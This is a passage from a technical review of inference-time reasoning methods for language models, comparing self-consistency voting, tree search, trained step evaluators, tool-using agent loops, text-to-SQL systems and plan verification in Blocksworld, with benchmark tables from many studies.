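Stronger models make fewer errors for voting to correct. In Loo (2025), *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98 percent on a set of competition problems with one chain and 99.6 percent with 15, using about 15 times the tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA from 20 chains, or one of the 250 questions tested. Loo used another model call to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, but sampling the chains takes the same number of tokens either way.

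A model that reasons at length makes more uniform mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on the mathematics set, voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors in either mode.

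### What a tree can do that a vote cannot

Tree search can choose among partial answers, while voting compares only finished ones, and this matters when most chains go wrong early. In the Game of 24 test by Yao and colleagues, about 40 percent of chains had a good first equation. The 4 percent of chains that succeeded were all in that group, so a chain with a good first equation succeeded about 10 percent of the time (0.04 / 0.4). An evaluator that reliably picked a good first equation would therefore more than double the success rate, even without improving any later step. Sampling more chains leaves each chain's chance of success at 4 percent.

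Early pruning can also save money. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a search that starts with up to 128 attempts and drops the lowest-rated quarter after every 2,048 tokens, for four rounds. If none finishes early, about a third continue to full length, which can be up to 64,000 tokens. The saving is worthwhile only if the ratings are accurate enough to keep the good attempts.

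Recent tests on mathematics show that the advantage can be narrow. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, gave every method 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem. A separately trained reward model that scores reasoning chose each method's final answer. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three budgets, on the hardest MATH500 problems and on AIME, a harder competition. Qwen3-32B ran with its reasoning mode off.

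| Benchmark and model | Repeated sampling | Ordinary tree search | Budget-aware tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 39.0% | **43.4%** |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 64.5% | **69.1%** |
| MATH500, Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 75.8% | **79.8%** |
| AIME, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 6.7% | **8.7%** |
| AIME, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7% | 16.3% | **17.6%** |
| AIME, Qwen3-32B | 28.5% | 27.8% | **31.1%** |

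Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search did worse than repeated sampling in five of the six rows. The new method, which explores widely at first and concentrates on finishing its best branches as the budget runs out, beat repeated sampling in every row, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The budget left out input tokens and the reward model's computation, so tree search used more computation than the budget shows. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that choosing among complete answers with a reward model performed best, and that tree search matched its accuracy but used much more computation.

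Ordinary tree search did much better than repeated sampling in Miyamoto and colleagues' physics test, averaging 23.7 percent against 14.7 percent with Qwen2.5-7B. But its evaluator had access to the reference answers. It rated each unfinished solution by completing it five times and counting how many completions were right. The result shows how much a tree can gain from a very good evaluator, but a user with a new problem has no reference answers to build this one.

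Trees also need a minimum token budget. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two later variants of ToT with small Llama models. One uses Monte Carlo tree search, and the other merges branches that look alike. With 3,000 tokens per problem and the 8-billion-parameter model, the Monte Carlo variant had no finished answer on 74 percent of MATH500 problems. At 10,000 tokens it still had none on 31 percent. The merging variant found answers sooner but used about 2,000 tokens whatever the budget, because it permanently discarded the branches it would have needed to continue. The study had no chain-of-thought baseline, so it can't show whether trees outperform chains.

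### Cost-aware tests of agents that use tools

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) applied the same accounting to agents, which call tools such as a search engine between reasoning steps. The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method beats on both accuracy and cost. The baseline was ReAct, in which a model cycles through a thought, an action and the result of that action. All methods used Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. Simhadri ran each method three times on 500 questions from HotpotQA, 500 claims from the fact-checking set FEVER, and 1,015 GSM8K problems, for which the only tool was a calculator.

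The table gives each method's gain over ReAct in percentage points, and its token use as a multiple of ReAct's.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, accuracy | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| One run, then one revision of the answer | +0.9 at 1.35× | +1.5 at 1.71× | +10.2 at 1.28× |
| Three runs, majority vote | +6.1 at 3.04× | +1.1 at 3.07× | +3.5 at 3.07× |
| Three runs, merged by a further call | +4.4 at 3.86× | +4.5 at 4.29× | +12.0 at 3.75× |
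| Reflexion, up to seven attempts | +7.7 at 5.08× | +16.2 at 5.34× | +9.0 at 1.53× |

On GSM8K, revising the answer once was clearly worthwhile, using about 10,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Merging three runs scored highest, 1.8 points above revision, but used about 510,000 more tokens than revision for each additional correct answer. On FEVER, the token-heavy Reflexion loop gained the most, using about 94,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer. On HotpotQA, the same loop needed about 486,000.

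Simhadri's explanation is that most GSM8K errors are slips in reasoning, which a second look can fix. On HotpotQA, the agent often repeated the same unhelpful searches or invented facts that the searches had not returned. A fresh run tended to fail in the same way and had to do all the searching again. A tree of agent runs would have the same problem, although Simhadri didn't test ToT.

The Reflexion figures are too favourable because the program checked each attempt against the reference answer, which a real user would not have, and stopped as soon as one was correct. Wang, Jain and colleagues' oracle test suggests that much of Reflexion's lead could disappear without the reference answer.

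### The reply on cost

Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that ToT needs far more computation than CoT. They recommend it only for tasks where CoT struggles, and say users can lower its cost, with some loss of accuracy, by keeping fewer states, using a cheaper evaluator, or stopping at the first solution. The later experiments support these points.

The Tree of Thoughts paper's strongest argument is that some problems stay unsolved however many chains the model samples. Its own best-of-100 result supported this, and in Wang, Jain and colleagues' run, 100 GPT-4 chains also produced no correct answer for 44 of the 100 puzzles. The argument applies only where the evaluator can recognise a promising partial solution. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) names the quality of the evaluator's ratings and computing cost as the main obstacles to tree search.

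Yao and colleagues also expected models to become much cheaper, and for this game they have. With GPT-4o, Fricke and colleagues paid less than half as much per puzzle as ToT had cost in 2023. Users who always want the newest model have saved less. Loo writes that frontier models charge more per token than their predecessors, and Miyamoto and colleagues report that frontier output tokens cost tens of dollars per million, not far from GPT-4's $60 in 2023.

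Lower token prices also make the other methods cheaper. If tokens cost a tenth of what GPT-4's did, ToT in Wang, Jain and colleagues' set-up would cost 16 cents per puzzle and 100 chains about 5 cents. ToT would still cost about three times as much, but the extra 11 cents would be easier to justify for a puzzle that the chains can't solve.

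## How accurate the evaluator must be: database queries and school mathematics

A tree repays its extra cost only if the evaluator keeps the branches that lead to a solution. Suppose the search keeps one state at each step, the generator always offers a correct continuation, and the evaluator picks it with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. The chance that the correct line survives is then:

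3 steps: 0.9³ = 0.73

10 steps: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

An evaluator accurate enough for the three steps of the Game of 24 may therefore fail on a ten-word crossword. To keep the correct line through all ten steps 90 percent of the time, it would have to be right about 99 percent of the time at each step.

This is an idealised calculation. Keeping several states or backtracking can make up for some bad ratings. Errors may also cluster on a few hard problems instead of occurring independently at each step. On the other hand, even a perfect evaluator can't help if the generator offers no correct continuation.

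*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses how small rating errors build up. In one example, a program writes a sequence of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, one at a time, and the sequence must not contain *c*. The evaluator's only mistake is to overrate every partial sequence that ends in *a*. If it overrates them by 10 percent, the program picks *a* 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. This is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 letters almost every sequence has too many *a*'s. The error changes how often each sequence appears, but every sequence still obeys the rule.

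In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, the ratings lag one step behind. They don't help choose the current step, but they can show that the previous step was bad. A search that only moves forward can't use this information. Rohatgi and colleagues designed a procedure that sometimes deletes the latest step, with a probability that depends on the ratings. They proved that, for a broad class of rating errors, its output does not get worse as the sequence gets longer.

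*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), explains that the A* search algorithm always finds the best solution if its evaluator never overestimates the remaining cost. Rating a solvable state "impossible" breaks this condition because it treats the remaining cost as infinite. GPT-4 made this error when it rejected correct crossword words. Nothing guarantees that a language model's ratings avoid it, so experiments have to measure how often it happens and how much it harms the results.

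### Three ways to use the same evaluator

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) kept the generator fixed and varied the evaluator. Their main task was turning English questions into SQL, the language programs use to query databases. One example question is how many different countries a group of swimmers come from. The correct query counts the distinct values in a column called "nationality". A plausible wrong query refers to a column called "country", and the database returns an error.

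Chen, White and colleagues drew 400 database questions from Spider and 300 from Bird, two public collections, with equal numbers at each difficulty level. This made the test harder than the full collections. For example, simple questions make up 60 percent of Bird's development set but only a third of the Bird sample. The researchers also used 500 word problems from GSM8K, which the model answered by writing Python programs.

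CodeLlama-13B, a larger sibling of the model in the RAT experiments, generated all the programs. The team combined it with three methods:

- In re-ranking, the generator writes five complete programs, and the system returns the one with the highest rating.
- In iterative correction, the generator rewrites the best program for up to ten rounds. The loop stops early if a rating exceeds 0.99 or fails to improve three times in a row.
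- In tree search, one step is an SQL clause or a line of Python. The program extends the highest-rated partial program, has the generator complete each extension, and gives the extension the rating of its best completion.

The tree search completes partial programs before evaluating them, whereas in ToT GPT-4 rates unfinished states directly. Chen, White and colleagues tried removing the completions to save time, but the models struggled to judge partial programs.

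### What a simulated evaluator showed

To control the evaluator's accuracy, the team first simulated an evaluator with access to the correct answers. In mathematics, a correct program scored 1 and a wrong one 0. For database queries, the score measured how much the first five rows of the result overlapped with those of the correct query. With probability τ the simulated evaluator returned the true score s, and otherwise it returned 1 − s.

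Even at τ = 0.9, an evaluator often picks the wrong program when it has several to choose from. In mathematics, where every score is 0 or 1, it prefers a correct program to a wrong one 90 percent of the time if ties are broken at random. If only one of five programs is correct, the evaluator picks it only 75 percent of the time, because each of the four wrong ones has a 10 percent chance of receiving a false top score. At τ = 0.8, it picks the correct program 55 percent of the time.

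Re-ranking improved linearly as τ rose. On the database questions, all three methods needed a τ of about 0.8 to beat greedy generation, in which the model writes a single program from its most probable tokens without an evaluator. Tree search did worst of the three at 0.8 and below, then improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook the others. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until τ reached 1.

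Chen, White and colleagues conclude that the two elaborate methods need an evaluator that is at least 90 percent accurate. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the crossover for tree search could lie between 80 and 90 percent, and it would probably change with a different generator, more steps per problem, or a search that keeps more states.

The results with a perfect evaluator show how much a tree could have gained:

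| CodeLlama-13B with a perfect evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy generation (no evaluator) | 62.3% | 16.0% | 39.4% |
| Re-ranking | 71.0% | 27.0% | 64.1% |
| Iterative correction | 76.0% | 32.7% | 66.0% |
| Tree search | 76.2% | 29.3% | 73.0% |

Tree search beat re-ranking by 5.2 points on Spider and 2.3 on Bird. The 8.9-point gap on GSM8K is uncertain because the team ran tree search on only 100 of the 500 problems, and the difference on those 100 was not statistically significant. Most Bird questions went unsolved whichever method was used, so the generator was the main limit there.

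A perfect evaluator also gives no guidance when every candidate fails. On Bird, iterative correction solved 25 questions that tree search missed, while tree search solved 15 that iterative correction missed. In 12 of the 25, tree search chose wrongly among partial programs with equal ratings. Such ties can occur early in a search, when no completion is right yet and every partial program scores zero.

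### Real evaluators and the value of running the code

Each real evaluator was prompted to judge whether a program was correct, and the probability of the token "Yes" served as the rating. The table shows how often each evaluator rated a correct program above a wrong one for the same question, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the rows marked "with results", a program that fails to run automatically scores 0, and the evaluator is given the output of programs that do run.

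| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B with results | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, further trained | 69.7% | 62.1% | – |
| CodeLlama-13B, further trained, with results | 88.5% | 85.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with results | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

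Among evaluators that did not run the code, only GPT-4 Turbo on school mathematics exceeded 90 percent accuracy. CodeLlama did no better than chance on Bird. The team read 50 of the pairs CodeLlama had misjudged, and in 25 of them it had preferred a query that could not run.

Most of the improvement came from checking whether the query runs. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on Bird, this check alone raised accuracy from 64.3 to 86.3 percent, and showing the output added 2.9 points. The gains on GSM8K were much smaller. A Python program for a word problem can run without errors and still add where it should subtract, and its output is a single number that may look as plausible as the right one.

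GPT-4 Turbo, which was too expensive for the full experiments, rated queries with an accuracy of about 76 percent. On Spider, the generator produced at least one correct query for 71.0 percent of the questions, and GPT-4 Turbo gave the top rating to a correct query for 63.0 percent. On Bird, the figures were 27.0 and 20.3 percent.

### Whole systems and their two kinds of failure

With the further-trained CodeLlama evaluator and the query results, the complete systems performed as follows:

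| Method | Spider | Bird | Seconds per Bird question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy generation | 62.3% | 16.0% | – |
| Re-ranking | 70.3% | 23.7% | 16.4 |
| Iterative correction | 68.0% | 26.3% | 84.5 |
| Tree search | 67.5% | 21.7% | 266.3 |

Tree search was slightly less accurate than re-ranking on both sets, though the differences could be due to chance, and it took 16 times as long on Bird. With real evaluators, neither of the elaborate methods showed a statistically significant gain over re-ranking on any of the three datasets.

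GPT-3.5 Turbo with results had reached exactly 90 percent on Spider, yet with this model as the evaluator, tree search scored 66.0 percent and re-ranking scored 67.0 percent. Reaching the threshold on a fixed set of pairs evidently does not guarantee success in a search. One likely reason is that a search keeps producing new programs and pursues those with the highest ratings, so it favors wrong programs that the evaluator overrates.

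Chen, White and colleagues examined the questions that re-ranking answered correctly and the elaborate methods did not. They sorted these failures into misjudgements, where the evaluator rated a wrong program above a correct one, and searches that ended before finding a correct program.

| Failures where re-ranking succeeded | Misjudged | Not found |
|---|---|---|
| Spider, iterative correction | 29 | 8 |
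| Spider, tree search | 17 | 11 |
| Bird, iterative correction | 9 | 8 |
| Bird, tree search | 12 | 12 |
| GSM8K, iterative correction | 30 | 18 |
| GSM8K, tree search | 6 | 3 |

Misjudgements caused at least half the failures in every row. In 15 of the 29 on Spider, iterative correction wrote the correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that got a higher rating. In tree search, a high rating for a wrong partial program kept the search on that branch and away from the correct ones.

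The other failures call for a longer search, with more samples per step or a later stopping point. That takes more time and may not help, because the evaluator might overrate a wrong program among the new ones.

The evaluator's errors were more extreme on GSM8K. Instead of writing a corrected program as instructed, CodeLlama often copied the old one and added explanations in ordinary English, so the result could not run. The evaluator still rated these results higher because the explanations shared words with the problem, and iterative correction scored only 10.2 percent, against 39.4 percent for greedy generation. When the evaluator also used a check that the program ran, along with the program's output, the score rose to 42.2 percent.

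### Larger models as generators and as evaluators

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*. They found that the generator matters more than the evaluator, and that larger models are much better generators but hardly better evaluators.

ToT itself was tested on the Game of 24 and on Knights and Knaves. In Knights and Knaves, each of three characters either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out from their statements who is which. Each thought settles the identity of one character.

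The researchers first replaced one role at a time with a simulation. With a simulated evaluator, larger generators did better, and in the Game of 24 their advantage grew as the evaluator became more accurate. With a simulated generator that proposed good steps at a fixed rate, small and large evaluators performed almost equally in the Game of 24 and slightly differently in Knights and Knaves.

They then used real models for both roles. The table gives the average share of correct answers per puzzle, with model sizes in billions of parameters. The 2B model is Google's Gemma, and the others are Meta's Llama.

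| Generator | Evaluator | Game of 24 | Knights and Knaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none, direct prompting | 2.3% | 17.6% |
| 8B | none, chain-of-thought | 1.6% | 17.7% |
| 8B | 2B | 0.2% | – |
| 8B | 8B | 1.3% | 20.5% |
| 8B | 70B | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| 70B | none, direct prompting | 3.5% | 39.9% |
| 70B | none, chain-of-thought | 10.4% | 40.4% |
| 70B | 2B | 10.8% | – |
| 70B | 8B | 33.4% | 52.0% |
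| 70B | 70B | 33.8% | 52.0% |

Upgrading the generator from 8B to 70B multiplied the Game of 24 score by 18 when the evaluator was 70B, while upgrading the evaluator from 8B to 70B added only 0.4 points when the generator was 70B. The earlier runs that mixed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had also suggested that the generator matters more than the evaluator.

But the evaluator can be too weak. With the 2B evaluator, ToT scored 10.8 percent, no better than chain-of-thought, while with the 8B evaluator it scored 33.4 percent. The paper states that changing the evaluator improved the Game of 24 score by no more than 13 percent, which doesn't fit these numbers. A fairer summary is that a better evaluator helps a lot only up to a point, which the 8B model had already reached here.

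Two details of the set-up made evaluation easier. A program removed obviously invalid steps, such as those that listed the wrong remaining numbers, before they reached the evaluator, and the search kept five states at each step. Part of the small generators' weakness was in merging three correct equations into one expression. They often copied an example from the prompt instead, though a few lines of ordinary code could have done the merging.

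The two studies are compatible because Chen, White and colleagues varied the evaluator's accuracy, while Chen, Wang and colleagues varied its size. The 8B and 70B models were about equally accurate as evaluators, so swapping them could not show what a more accurate one would add. With the simulated evaluator, ToT was often worse than chain-of-thought on Knights and Knaves and overtook it only when the evaluator was highly accurate, much as tree search did on the database questions.

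A simple model shows why either role can be the bottleneck. Suppose the generator offers a good step with probability g, the evaluator keeps it with probability e, and a solution takes three steps:

P(success) = (g × e)³

Improving whichever is weaker, the generator or the evaluator, helps most. With g = 0.5 and e = 0.9, the search succeeds 9 percent of the time. A perfect evaluator would raise this to only 12.5 percent, but increasing g to 0.9 would raise it to 53 percent. With g = 0.95 and e = 0.6, the search succeeds 19 percent of the time. A perfect generator would raise this to only 22 percent, but increasing e to 0.9 would raise it to 63 percent.

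*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) reports both limits in one experiment, using puzzles that leave out some information the model has to ask for. Unreliable evaluators made search methods less effective, but weak models also proposed such poor questions that the evaluator often had no good ones to choose from.

The studies also used different baselines. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared ToT with the average quality of single answers and did not test re-ranking. ToT's lead over chain-of-thought with their 70B model, 33.8 percent to 10.4 percent, therefore includes any gain an evaluator could have produced just by choosing among complete answers.

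### Evaluators trained to judge steps

Researchers can train an evaluator instead of prompting a general model to rate states. A process reward model rates each step of a solution, and an outcome reward model rates the finished solution. According to *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026), an influential step evaluator from 2023 learned from 800,000 steps that people had labelled.

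Hand labelling is expensive, so many later projects estimate the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method. A model writes N continuations from an unfinished solution, and the latest step receives the fraction that reach the known answer:

label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

A step gets the label 0.75 if six of its eight continuations succeed. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, object that a wrong step can still have a successful continuation. In the earlier test with inserted arithmetic errors, DeepSeek's R1 models recovered more than half the time, so the wrong steps would have received labels above 0.5 on average.

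The objection matters less for search, where the aim is to predict whether a state can still lead to the answer. But the label depends on which model wrote the continuations, so a weaker generator may be unable to recover from a step labeled promising.

Trained evaluators have not made tree search reliably better than sampling. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independent chains on GSM8K and MATH, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They scored both methods by best of k, where k is the number of finished solutions. The table shows beam search's lead in percentage points on MATH problems of different difficulty, with DeepSeekMath and one trained step evaluator.

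| MATH problems | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no such problems in training | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search helped when each method could finish only one solution. When each could finish 32, it fell far behind, especially on harder problems, where search ought to help most. Yu and colleagues traced the failures by completing each partial solution many times to see which ones could still succeed. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches, the evaluator had at some point discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the answer.

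The comparison favours independent chains in one respect, because best of k assumes a perfect judge. But it also favours beam search, which writes eight candidates for every path it keeps and so generated far more text than the same number of independent chains.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* used a realistic final judge and found a much smaller difference. Over 23 sets of problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.7 percent when its step evaluator chose among eight complete solutions, and 71.9 percent with the best form of beam search. A majority vote, which needs no evaluator, scored 71.4 percent. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 79.8 percent of the problems, so on about 7 percent of the problems the evaluator chose a wrong solution when a right one was available.

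The study also explains why the tree gained nothing. The correlation between a step's rating and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Choosing among complete solutions can rely on the last rating, while beam search has to act on the early ones. Generating 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't help a search that kept only one state. It scored 71.2 percent with 20 candidates and 71.6 percent with 6.

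### How good evaluators are in 2026

Evaluators have improved a great deal since the GPT-4 Turbo experiments, at least on mathematics. ProcessBench, a widely used test, asks the evaluator to find the first wrong step in a solution or to confirm that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and on sound solutions, so an evaluator that approves everything scores zero. Fan and colleagues report these results:

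| Evaluator | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, trained on human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B, trained on estimated labels and a stronger model's | 78.3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Instruct, prompted | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained by Fan and colleagues | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 |

Fan and colleagues' method trains a model on only 3,200 solutions, without giving it step labels. The model reads a solution, writes out its checks, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Only the prediction earns a reward, but because careful checking leads to better predictions, the training also improved the step labels. The method worked less well on agents that search and use tools, where the same 4B model identified the first wrong step in 49.1 percent of runs, up from 43.7 percent before training.

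High scores on familiar mathematics don't carry over to harder problems. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, and had experts grade all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours. The 72B Qwen evaluator's F1 score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on these solutions. GPT-5 was the best evaluator, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent on individual steps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps an evaluator accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects.

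Weak evaluators approved almost every step. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps but rejected only about 10 percent of the wrong ones. Both rates can be calculated for each model from its published balanced accuracy and balanced F1 scores. As the evaluator in a tree search, Llama would prune almost nothing, and the search would be little better than random.

GPT-5's scores also contradict the assumption of independent errors in the calculation at the start of this section. Its two rates on individual steps work out at 94 and 79 percent, so it accepted at most 94 percent of the correct steps. If its errors were independent, it would accept every step of a correct nine-step proof, about the average length, at most 59 percent of the time. Its scores on whole proofs imply that it passed at least 86 percent of the correct ones. The errors must therefore cluster in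 certain proofs, so multiplying a per-step accuracy overstates how quickly a search loses the correct line.

Clustering also has a drawback, since an evaluator that misjudges a state because the problem is hard for it will probably make the same mistake when asked again. This fits the equal-cost experiments, in which three ratings per state did hardly better than one.

### Database queries since 2024

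*When LLM Meets Tree Search* notes that automatic methods for labelling steps are still limited to narrow domains such as mathematics. They also suit database queries, because a computer can run a query and compare its result with that of a known correct query. Newer systems use this feedback much more than Chen, White and colleagues did and score far higher, partly because their generators are stronger and the 2024 test used a harder sample of questions.

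Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-SQL*, built a tree search that doesn't ask a model for ratings. The search constructs a query through actions such as rephrasing the question, choosing tables, writing the query and revising it after an error. To rate a finished query y, the program samples N other queries and counts how many give the same result when it runs them:

R(y) = (number of samples whose result matches that of y) / N

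This method scored 69.7 percent on Bird's development set using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with no further training. The best earlier system of this kind, which used GPT-4o, scored 2.5 points lower. The rating is a form of self-consistency, so it also fails when most samples misread the question in the same way.

Other teams use the database mainly for training. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes SQL-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for queries that run and return the right result. It scores 88.6 percent on Spider and 66.6 percent on Bird's development set. *Reward-SQL* (2025) combines this approach with a trained step evaluator. Its model writes a query as a series of parts that can each run separately, so the evaluator can judge each part by its output. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 70.3 percent on Bird. The step evaluator guides training and then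 chooses among complete queries, as in re-ranking.

*A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) reports 75.68 percent on Bird's private test set, the highest score for a single model at the time. During training, the system ran sampled queries and rewarded the model when they returned the correct results. To answer a new question, it samples several queries and applies self-consistency without tree search.

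## Planning problems and external verifiers

The rules of a planning problem define which actions are possible and what counts as success, so a short program can check any plan with certainty. A database query is harder to check because it can run and still answer the wrong question.

The standard test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks into a required arrangement. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the hand's four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting one down on the table, stacking one on another, and unstacking one from another. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

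Suppose C stands on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

After step 2, a solver might put A on B because that meets half the goal. But B can't move onto C with A on top of it, so the hand would have to take A off again. Each of these moves is legal, but the detour adds actions to the plan. A bad move in Blocksworld can always be reversed, unlike a bad opening in the Game of 24, so it ruins a plan only if the number of actions is limited.

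A program called VAL checks a plan by testing whether each action is allowed, in order, and updating the positions of the blocks as it goes. It then compares the final arrangement with the goal. Researchers also use Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names. For example, an action might be called "succumb" and require a condition called "pain". A model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks should do worse on this version.

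### Self-critique against a program

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how much GPT-4 gains from checking its own answers. They used the 100 Game of 24 puzzles from the ToT experiments, 100 graph-colouring problems, and 100 problems from each version of Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the solver colours every point in a small network, using a limited number of colours, so that no two connected points match.

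GPT-4 proposed an answer, then checked it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, the next prompt included its criticism and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a program checked the answer, and its feedback either marked the answer as wrong or identified the first error. In the simplest version, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question again until the program accepted an answer.

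| GPT-4, problems solved | One answer | Self-critique | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | 15 fresh answers, program checks | 25 fresh answers, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

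Self-critique did worse than a single answer on everything except ordinary Blocksworld. In the Game of 24 this happened even though GPT-4 judged 87 percent of test expressions correctly, just below the 90 percent that tree search needed in the database experiments. The reason is that correct answers are so rare. Of 100 first answers, about 5 are right and 95 are wrong. GPT-4 rejected 20.7 percent of right expressions and accepted 10.4 percent of wrong ones, so it would accept about

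right answers: 5 × 0.793 ≈ 4

wrong answers: 95 × 0.104 ≈ 10

Most of the accepted answers would therefore be wrong. The actual share of wrong answers was probably even higher, because GPT-4's accuracy was only 71 percent on expressions it had written itself.

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, rejecting 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. Its accuracy across all the Mystery plans was 79.6 percent, but a program that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4 percent. For 72 of 100 correct colourings, GPT-4 also complained about a connection that the network did not contain.

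Part of the collapse came from how Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a verdict. When they told it to reason step by step before judging, its accuracy on Game of 24 expressions rose to 98.8 percent, and the self-critique loop solved 32 percent of the puzzles, up from 3 percent. That is close to the 38 percent it solved when a program did the checking, though the step-by-step checks used 17 times as many output tokens. The same change did not help on Blocksworld, where the score went from 55 to 53 percent, or on graph colouring, where it went from 2 percent to 0.

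Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that GPT-4 mostly needs enough guesses and a reliable checker. Their results support this on three of the four problem sets. On Blocksworld, however, telling GPT-4 the first faulty action in its plan raised the score from 60 to 87 percent, compared with 72 percent from 25 fresh answers. A plan with one illegal action may need only a small repair, whereas in Game of 24, learning that an expression equals 12 gives little hint of how to reach 24.

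### Spelling out how to check a plan

Self-critique worked much better in a later study, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, with 16 solved examples in the planning prompt and up to ten rounds of criticism and revision. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised the model's accuracy from 49.8 to 85.5 percent, and to 89.3 percent when the model voted five times on each verdict. With VAL as the checker, accuracy reached 91.5 percent.

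The full prompt contained the rules of the game and instructions to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues then removed these instructions one after another, testing on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Instructions for the check (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | First plan | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, three-step procedure, "verify each action" | 55.7% | 79.5% |
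| Three-step procedure, "verify each action" | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| "Verify each action" | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Verify the plan by chain-of-thought | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Simply asking the model to reason through the plan barely helped, and Stechly and colleagues found the same with GPT-4 on Blocksworld. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A model can check a plan fairly well if it has to track the blocks action by action, as VAL does.

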